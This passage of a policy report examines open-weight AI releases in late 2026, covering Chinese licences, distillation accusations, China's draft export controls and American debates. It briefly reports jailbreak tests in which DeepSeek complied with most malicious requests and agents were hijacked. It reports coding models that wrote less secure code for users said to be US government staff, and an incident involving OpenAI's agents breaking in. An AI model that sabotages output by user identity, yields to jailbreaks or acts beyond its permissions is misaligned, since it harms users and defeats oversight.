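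Under a restriction added in the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". K3.1 Pro has the same two kinds of condition, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Meta set the same $20 million limit for hosts of Muse Spark Open in October.

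Early prices give some evidence of how well the restriction works. Willison found that seven hosting companies offered K3 on OpenRouter on the day of its release, and that most matched Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Under a permissive licence, competition would normally push prices below the developer's own. The agreements may have kept prices up, or K3 may have been expensive to run while few companies had tuned their servers for it. Moonshot cut its own price by a third with K3.1 Pro.

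Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max under a custom licence too, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. DeepSeek and Z.ai still use the MIT licence, so not every Chinese developer has tightened its terms. Terms have tightened most on the models that cost the most to train, which are also the ones rival hosts gain the most from serving without paying the developer. The restriction hardly affects ordinary users who download K3.1 Pro, and the licence doesn't widen the gap between open and closed models.

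### Why did Alibaba withhold Qwen4-Max?

Alibaba most likely withheld Qwen4-Max's weights to protect its revenue. It sells the model from servers in Singapore, Virginia, Frankfurt, Tokyo and elsewhere, which also partly addresses foreign concerns about sending data to China. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than for Qwen3.8-Max. The model also uses a quarter fewer parameters at a time, 71 billion instead of 95 billion. If the weights were public, other hosts could use this efficiency to compete with Alibaba. Alibaba also encrypts part of the reasoning the API returns between turns, which makes the model harder for a rival to copy by distillation.

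Qwen4-Max lacked the kind of lead that was associated with keeping a model closed in Habibi's data. Alibaba's launch figures showed mixed results against K3.1 Pro, whose weights were already public.

| Test, as reported by TecAdmin | Qwen4-Max | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 46.7 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
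| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 67.2 | 59.6 |

Alibaba ran these tests itself. If the results are roughly right, a customer who wanted an open model already had a good alternative, and withholding Qwen4-Max didn't keep similar abilities out of public reach. Alibaba may still have judged that its cloud customers would choose Qwen for reasons other than a lead in performance, such as price or the other Alibaba software they use.

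Cyber risk is a weaker explanation for why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights. The decision can look like another precaution because Ding and Anderson report it in the same article as the cuts in offensive skill at Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba. But Stan reports that Alibaba removed attack-related training data from Qwen4-Max and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Moonshot and Tencent took similar steps so that they could publish their weights. After Moonshot's cuts, K3.1 Pro still scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, about 20 points above GLM-5.3, according to the figures ITHome reproduces. If a model that good at exploiting software flaws was fit to publish, Alibaba would need a special reason to think Qwen4-Max was not, and it seems to have offered none.

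China's draft export rules, which could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models, fit the timing better than a desire for revenue does. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, the Ministry of Commerce proposed the rules in October, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November. Alibaba presumably wanted revenue just as much in August, so something else may have changed in between. If the final rules require it, a company can cut off foreign access to its API, but it can't recall weights it has already released.

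Moonshot and Tencent both published weights after the draft appeared, which weakens this explanation. They may have thought their models fell outside it, or wanted to publish before it took effect. Alibaba has more foreign business to lose and could reasonably have been more careful. The August release came within weeks of K3, so competition may explain why Alibaba opened a flagship at all. If so, the August release was the unusual decision, and the November one needs no special explanation.

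Alibaba's next steps should help distinguish between these explanations. If it is protecting sales, it may publish Qwen4-Max once a stronger successor is on the market, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2. If it is waiting for the rules, it could release the weights once the final text permits, even without a successor. If it fears misuse, it would keep the weights private even after a successor is on sale and the rules permit release.

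### Companies that never opened their best models

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has always kept its main Doubao models closed. In August 2025 it released the weights of Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, but that was far from its best. ByteDance has a popular chatbot, a cloud business and a huge number of users in its other apps, so it needs outside developers less than Moonshot or Z.ai does. It is also one of China's largest AI companies, so its decision to keep its main models closed needs explaining if open release is a national policy.

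Baidu, the search company, moved in the opposite direction. Its chief executive, Robin Li, long defended closed models, but Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success had made it hard to sell paid access to a middling model. Alibaba's flagship models went from closed to open and back to closed. These companies seem to decide anew with each generation, based on how strong the model is and what competitors are giving away.

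### How much do Chinese models owe to American ones?

Chinese developers may be staying close to the frontier partly by distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they targeted Claude's strengths, such as coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

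Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and the details of their requests. Outsiders can't check this because the records are private. Anthropic also sells a competing product and used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Neither fact makes the accusation false, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic invented the detail about MiniMax.

DeepSeek had already answered an earlier accusation from OpenAI. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it denied training R1 by copying the outputs of OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have contained text written by other companies' models. Critics of Anthropic pointed out that the company had itself trained on other people's books and had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. That is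 a fair complaint about hypocrisy, but it doesn't affect whether the fraudulent accounts existed.

The volumes differ greatly between the three companies. The last column assumes, for illustration, 5,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens at 5,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 17 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 65 billion |

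The 150,000 exchanges amount to about 0.005 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train the base model behind R1, so they can't have supplied most of a DeepSeek model's knowledge. But a small number of good examples can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a finished base model to reason or use tools, and 13 million exchanges could have been a large share of the data MiniMax used at that stage. Anthropic could count only the accounts it caught, and it couldn't see answers taken from other companies' models.

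The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* says that DeepSeek's technical paper on V4 discusses distillation. That doesn't confirm the accusation, because DeepSeek may have distilled one of its own models.

Distillation also requires access to the model being copied. A developer has to wait for an American model to launch, collect its answers and train on them, so heavy copying would produce a lag of roughly a few months. Independent work would produce a similar lag if good ideas spread slowly. The uneven scores of Chinese models don't show which explanation is right either. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to closed models on popular tests but fell far behind on cyber and mathematics. American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy in cyber, but Moonshot may instead have concentrated on the tests its customers care about.

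GLM-5.3 is the best evidence against copying as the main explanation. It came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, yet Z.ai could hardly have collected millions of answers from a model that only selected defenders could use. Z.ai may have distilled Anthropic's public models, which share some of the same skills, but their safeguards should have blocked most requests for working exploits. Z.ai probably had to teach GLM-5.3 much of that ability itself, so blocking every fraudulent account would not necessarily keep such skills exclusive to American companies.

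## Will the Chinese government restrict open releases?

Chinese developers could stop publishing weights if their government told them to, even if they stayed close to the frontier. By early December 2026 Beijing did not appear to have blocked any release. It had proposed export rules that would require a licence for the weights of China's largest and strongest models, and had promised to grant that licence automatically to open releases. Companies already have to register before they export anything on the draft list. How much the rules would restrict open weights depends mainly on whether officials keep that promise and how broadly they interpret a separate ban on AI tools for cyberattack.

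### What Beijing said before the draft

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many observers took this as a full endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought they had read too much into one line. Xi made four points about AI, and in the second he called for greater awareness of risk and for keeping the technology secure and controllable. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 government plan, drafted before large language models existed.

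Chinese policy often pairs development with security. A 2023 regulation on generative AI, for example, commits the state to giving both equal weight. Open models help with development. According to Webster, they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on the high prices of American companies, whose government limits China's access to chips.

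Officials were discussing the security half at the same time. Reuters reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had met over the past month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also took part. The talks covered closed models, some open-weight models and unreleased models. Reuters' three sources said nothing was settled and any limits might apply only to future models.

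The participants also discussed making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal core AI technology, and restricting certain investors in Chinese AI start-ups. Chinese officials particularly feared that the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is good at finding software flaws, against China. They agreed with Chinese security companies that the country needed its own advanced cyber AI.

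### What the October draft covers

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to a catalogue, first issued in 2001, of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Announcement 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence.

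Five of the AI items matter most for open weights. The table follows the descriptions by Jincheng Tongda & Neal and by another law firm, Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed status | Possible effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes and disguises malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Banned | Could stop the release of a model with strong hacking skills |
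| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Banned | Would stop the release of the weights even if the data stays in China |
| Large models trained on China's "important data" | Licence | Same, with exceptions |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks | Licence | Could cover a model that is good at finding flaws |
| Core technology of large models above any of three thresholds | Licence | Covers the weights of most leading models |

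China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked. A developer is exempt from that item if such data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the data it used and it meets several other conditions, or if the important data is lawfully public. These exceptions don't protect a model that crosses one of the three thresholds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combined the two items, describing the size threshold as applying to models trained on important data. Both law firms list them separately. That reading would make the draft considerably broader, because a developer could avoid important data altogether and still need a licence.

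The AI list also includes chip design, clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors, voice recognition, and software that translates China's minority languages.

The ministry described the revision as routine work not aimed at any particular country, and said that most AI technology could still leave China freely. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the revision was "more than routine maintenance". The catalogue's history gives his view some support, since Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020 after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

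### The three thresholds

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of these conditions:

1. Training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. The model has at least two trillion parameters.
3. Its abilities are "globally leading", which means among the world's top ten.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for speeding up training and use. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the 10^26 FLOP threshold also appears in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and California's AI law SB 53, and no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

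The parameter threshold suits Chinese models better than one based on FLOP alone, which would make them look weaker than they are. Most of the large ones use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so they need less computing to train than their size suggests. But a developer could deliberately keep a model just under two trillion parameters, and better design may also keep a capable model below that limit. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which it released in late November on a 750-billion-parameter base, performs as well as models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

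The top-ten condition would cover many models that don't meet the other two. Rankings can come from "mainstream" Chinese or foreign testing organisations or from large industry platforms, and can be based on overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft doesn't name any ranking bodies, and they often disagree. ChinaTalk notes that a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough. Akin adds that the ranking at the time of export is the one that counts, so a model could fall out of scope if its developer delays exporting it.

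The next table applies the thresholds to four models as if their developers were exporting them for the first time under the final rules. The FLOP column relies on ChinaTalk's statement that no Chinese model has crossed that threshold.

| Model | 10^26 FLOP | Two trillion parameters | World top ten | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes, fourth on one index at launch | Yes |
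| Qwen3.8-Max | No | Yes, 2.4 trillion | Yes, fifth on the same index | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | No | No, 1.6 trillion | Plausible on usage or efficiency | Probably |
| GLM-5.3 | No | No | Plausible on a specialised ability such as cyber | Probably |

GLM-5.3 might also fall under the item on discovering software flaws, because it is best at finding and exploiting them. The ministry expects exporters to judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. A cautious legal department would probably treat the last two models as covered, since some published ranking is bound to place each of them in the top ten. In practice the third condition would cover nearly every near-frontier Chinese model, whatever its size.

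None of this affects the copies already online. The draft excludes AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication, and the developers of all four models have published their weights. Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign partner K3's unpublished training code if that code counts as core technology. The exclusion presumably wouldn't cover a successor built on published weights either, because the new weights would not yet be public.

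### When the computing threshold would start to matter

Suppose the largest Chinese training run takes C FLOP today and that figure multiplies by g each year. The time in years until a run reaches 10^26 is

t = ln(10^26 / C) / ln g.

If C is 2 × 10^25, the threshold is five times the size of the largest run, so fivefold annual growth would reach it in one year.

| Yearly growth in the largest run | Years to 10^26 FLOP | Date, counting from October 2026 |
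|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 1.0 | October 2027 |
| Threefold | 1.5 | Spring 2028 |
| Twofold | 2.3 | Early 2029 |

Fivefold growth may be too fast for China now, because an American rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the rule would most affect the large training runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group also told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

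The size threshold will matter much sooner. Z.ai designed its delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion. According to ChinaTalk, it is reasonable to expect the next models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Meituan (a delivery company that also builds AI models) to pass two trillion as well. By the time a Chinese training run reaches 10^26 FLOP, the developer will probably already need a licence because of the model's size.

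### How an open release would get its licence

Publishing new weights would itself be an export. A model counts as public only after its developer has released it, so the exclusion for public models can't cover the first release. The ministry has promised an automatic licence for that release, which it says would let a company export almost as soon as it files. It made the promise in answers to reporters, which the technology news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

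| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Uses it through an API, app or website | Outside the rules |
| Runs a lightweight version on a phone or other device | Outside the rules |
| Downloads newly published weights | Automatic licence for the developer |
| Uses a copy in the developer's own overseas cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| Receives the weights privately to run on its own servers | Ordinary licence |

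A Chinese company would find it easier to publish a model's weights to the world than to license them privately to one foreign bank. This is odd for a rule about controlling technology, but it makes sense if the ministry wants to protect the reach of open models while monitoring private technology sales. The rule also gives companies with foreign corporate customers a reason to publish.

The automatic licence, which accounts for most of the draft's effect on open weights, is also its least finished part. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to assume that the easier procedures already exempt them, because those procedures depend on the final catalogue and on rules for handling applications. Akin notes that officials haven't released all the details.

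Officials would also have to decide what counts as open-sourcing. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have custom licences, so neither is open source in the strict sense. The ministry didn't say in its answers whether a release on such terms would qualify. If officials applied the strict definition, Moonshot might have to loosen its licence or go through the ordinary process. Officials probably won't apply it, since they and Chinese companies routinely call these releases open source, but a company planning a flagship release would want confirmation.

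Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the ordinary licensing process, which has two stages. Before serious negotiations, an exporter asks the local commerce authorities for a letter approving its intention to export, and they have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence, which takes up to 15 more business days. This procedure doesn't fit a model posted on Hugging Face, which has no foreign buyer or contract.

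Even so, the waiting time alone would not push the best Chinese models far from the frontier, so a refusal would matter far more than a delay. The two stages add up to 45 business days, or about 63 calendar days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights. If Moonshot had applied only once the model was finished, the lag would have been about 127 days, well under half a year.

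Akin describes the automatic licence as available only for restricted technologies, so a company could not get one to publish something on the banned list. The banned item that should most concern open developers is the one on malicious code, which covers technologies that meet set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure or government systems. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that it may matter whether a system is designed specially or mainly for such uses. On that reading, a general programming model that is good at hacking would stay off the banned list. If officials instead looked only at what a model can do, a successor to GLM-5.3 could be illegal to publish. GLM-5.3's results in Irregular's attack tests suggest that a general model could easily meet that standard.

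### The registration duty already in force

The ban and the licence are only proposals, but a duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets a foreign owner take control of it, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Exports already under way on 16 October must also be registered. The company must report the technology's recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

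ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary register, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

The rule on changes of ownership follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. Under the rule, a company could no longer escape the restrictions by moving its headquarters abroad. This part of the announcement covers acquisitions, so it would hardly affect a developer that only uploads its weights.

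So far the duty doesn't seem to have slowed any developer down. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying that companies could continue commercialising "as usual". A state outlet has an interest in reassuring foreign customers. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is over the size threshold, as quickly in November as it did K3's in July, before the duty existed.

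ChinaTalk also noted that the exemption for published technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. That deadline may have contributed to some of the autumn's open releases, which would make them weaker evidence of what developers will do afterwards.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. A commentary in Global Times (2026), a state-run newspaper, confirmed the closure and still described the controls as proposals. Its author, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accused foreign media of sensationalising a routine revision and repeated the promise of immediate approval for open-source releases. The government hasn't given a date for the final text.

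### Is Beijing closing the door?

The evidence that Beijing is turning against open release consists of the July meetings, a draft that treats weights as controlled technology, and new safety standards that the state planning agency said in November it was speeding up. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max a month after the announcement may also be evidence, although it had commercial reasons too. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*, a South Korean commentary, says China used to champion open source but is beginning to change its position, and traces the change to Manus. But the restriction it describes is mild, since it says readers won't lose DeepSeek or Qwen and new open releases will pass as soon as the developer files.

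The draft is also gentler than what officials discussed in July, when they were considering limits on foreign access to the best models, including closed ones. The October text leaves API access alone and promises a nearly instant licence for open releases. The ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand, and they had strong reasons to argue for both changes.

Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, takes a similar view with more enthusiasm. It describes a shift from fearing the loss of foreign technology to protecting technology that others want, and sees the export catalogue as leverage against American limits on chips. It insists that being able to control exports doesn't mean closing the country.

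However, Webster observed in August that the Chinese government could already stop its companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. A phone call from the right ministry would probably have been enough. If so, the draft mainly gives Beijing an easier and more predictable way to use a power it already had. Officials would learn of each covered release in advance and have published grounds for refusing it. They could also halt open releases by ending the automatic licence, without writing a new law.

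Webster himself thought Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. He wrote two months before the draft, but the draft is consistent with his view, since an undecided government might well start by collecting registrations. Thorbecke's reading best fits the draft's treatment of ordinary models, and Webster's explains why the draft leaves so much unsettled. The idea that Beijing is ending open releases is right only for specialised attack tools, which the draft would ban outright.

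### Which risks could change Beijing's mind

Webster reasoned that officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because they let the companies publish the models. He then asked what might make a future model unacceptable, drawing on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

Webster doubts that political dissent would lead the government to restrict open releases, though many people expect it to because open models could help opponents of the Communist Party get around censorship. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to pass identity checks on platforms that the state watches closely, and AI-written messages would be as traceable as any others. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Developers also train models to observe political discipline. This last point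 is the weakest, since such training is often easy to undo, but his argument doesn't need it because the internet would still be censored whichever model a dissident used at home.

Webster thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a much more likely reason for a clampdown. In August he wrote that this risk had evidently not yet led the government to restrict releases, and he cited the British and American finding that Chinese models were well behind the best closed ones. That evidence soon became dated. Three days before his article appeared, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, which was much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, published in November, was better still.

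The October draft fits his expectation. The ministry's main example when explaining the AI controls was the danger of AI-generated malicious code, and it warned that such technology could threaten national security if it reached non-state actors. Ding and Anderson also quote Charles Li, chief analyst at the security research group TeamT5, who thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber abilities as strategic assets. If officials mainly fear attacks, they might not restrict open models until criminals use a Chinese one to do serious damage inside China, but if they mainly want to keep a strategic asset, they could restrict a strong model before any attack.

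CrowdStrike's report that a China-linked group used DeepSeek against targets abroad would therefore worry Beijing less than it worries Washington. A comparable attack on a Chinese hospital network or power company would be a much harder test of the automatic licence.

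## Could American or European law stop open releases?

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned developers from publishing model weights. American officials came closest in July, when they considered several ways to keep American companies away from Chinese open models, but they backed off after an outcry from the industry. Some bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model. They could stop an American company from publishing one, but could do much less about a Chinese company, which can upload its weights whatever American law says. The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on the developers of the largest open models but doesn't ban release.

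### American policy before 2026

In October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study whether the government should restrict open weights. The department looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It reported in July 2024 that it didn't have enough evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for later models. It recommended that officials monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

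California's legislature went further the next month with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep their models from helping cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and to keep the ability to shut them down. The final text required a shutdown ability only for copies that the developer controlled, so an opinion piece, From the New World's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*, exaggerates when it calls the bill a de facto ban on open-source AI. But developers could still have been held responsible for what other people did with modified copies, unless those people had spent more than $10 million on the changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead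 of how people used them.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model anyway. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

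Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved federal policy from tolerating open weights to promoting them. According to The Jerusalem Post, it called for developers to make open models freely available to anyone in the world. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would also check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

### The plans against Chinese models

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts by some officials to restrict Chinese open models in 2025. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported further options from the summer of 2026, including sanctions and barring cloud companies from dealing with the developers.

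| Option | When officials considered it | What it would have done | What it would have left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, a trade blacklist | 2025 and 2026 | Required a licence for American exports to a listed developer | Weights already online |
| Security advisory | 2025 | Discouraged companies from using Chinese models | Everything, for companies that ignored it |
| Order on hosting | 2025 | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability | Hosting abroad |
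| Supply-chain rules | 2025 | Treated Chinese open models as a supply-chain risk | Releases and use abroad |
| Ban on cloud business with the developers | 2026 | Stopped American cloud companies from dealing with them | Copies on customers' own machines |

None of these would have forbidden Moonshot or Alibaba to publish anything. A place on the Entity List does not seem to cut off American access to a company's models, although Axios reports that it effectively would. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, but Z.ai kept publishing its GLM models, and Hugging Face was using one of them 18 months later.

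Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four attempts in 2025. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and the launch of Kimi K3 gave the national security side a new argument. One of Axios' sources expected procurement rules, blacklist threats and public pressure on companies rather than an outright ban.

The officials had some evidence for their concern. In a 2025 CAISI test cited by the Manhattan Institute, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the American government.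 But OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights alone don't explain the weakness. The Manhattan Institute also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in any model.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, blamed the closed developers for the push. He wrote that they were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies had proposed a way to ban open-source models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) more cautiously says that closed developers would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. They clearly would, but that doesn't show that their safety concerns are insincere.

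An outright ban would also have been nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the files, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Officials could have policed large cloud companies fairly easily, but doing so would have hurt American users considerably. By April, Chinese developers accounted for more than 45 percent of weekly volume on OpenRouter, according to the Manhattan Institute.

By 24 July the White House was defending open weights and criticizing distillation instead, Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, so any distillation could have affected only the last weeks of Kimi K3's training. Focusing on distillation let officials act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open models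 in general.

### The industry letter and the Hugging Face case

That day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first and didn't mention China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

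The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since outsiders can't see when such a model has been breached or has gone wrong. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers access to computing, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also wanted it to leave ordinary distillation alone and pursue only unlawful copying.

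Hugging Face signed the letter, and its own experience that month is the best example of open weights helping a defender, although the letter doesn't cite it. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after a closed model's safeguards had blocked its requests. According to the Indian Express, the closed model was probably Claude Fable 5. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the case to argue against limits on open models but wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

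The case supports the signatories because a company under attack may have no time to apply for special access to a closed model, and may not want to send evidence of the break-in to another company. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so Hugging Face didn't need a frontier model. But OpenAI and Anthropic give registered security organisations fuller access to their models, and a company that had registered beforehand might not have needed GLM. Attackers had access to the same weights, so one successful investigation can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

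### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he didn't sign it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

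Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst case might be a model that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and seriously misaligned models, and thinks open weights may well add to these risks. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers, so banning them from using Chinese models would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

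He proposed instead that the United States stop selling powerful chips to China, crack down on smuggling and act against industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, exempting less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. He acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons out of self-interest.

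Testing might in practice favor closed models over open ones. A closed model would presumably get credit for monitoring and account bans, while testers of an open model would have to assume that somebody will remove its refusals and retrain it, as OpenAI assumed with gpt-oss. A closed model could therefore pass while an open model with identical abilities failed. The different results would reflect a real difference in risk. Amodei's rule could also stop many of the releases that a ban would stop, while leaving harmless open models alone.

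The effect on open releases depends largely on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei didn't specify. If the result is simply published, testing only delays release. AISI and CAISI completed their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 during Moonshot's 11-day wait before release. A 30-day test starting at launch would have added 19 days to the same wait for K3.1 Pro and raised its lag at release from 64 days to 83, which is still near-frontier. If the developer may not release the weights of a model that fails, the test becomes a ban on dangerous open weights.

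Amodei also disputed the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, using biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, showed that defence would take years even in the best case. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines within a year, but manufacturing and distributing enough for the world took much longer, and those steps are hard to speed up with better AI.

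This objection remains despite the Hugging Face case, but the biology example doesn't refute the letter on cybersecurity. A policy could address both concerns by letting developers publish models that are useful for network defence if they first remove dangerous biological knowledge, which may be possible through filtering.

### The August framework leaves open models out

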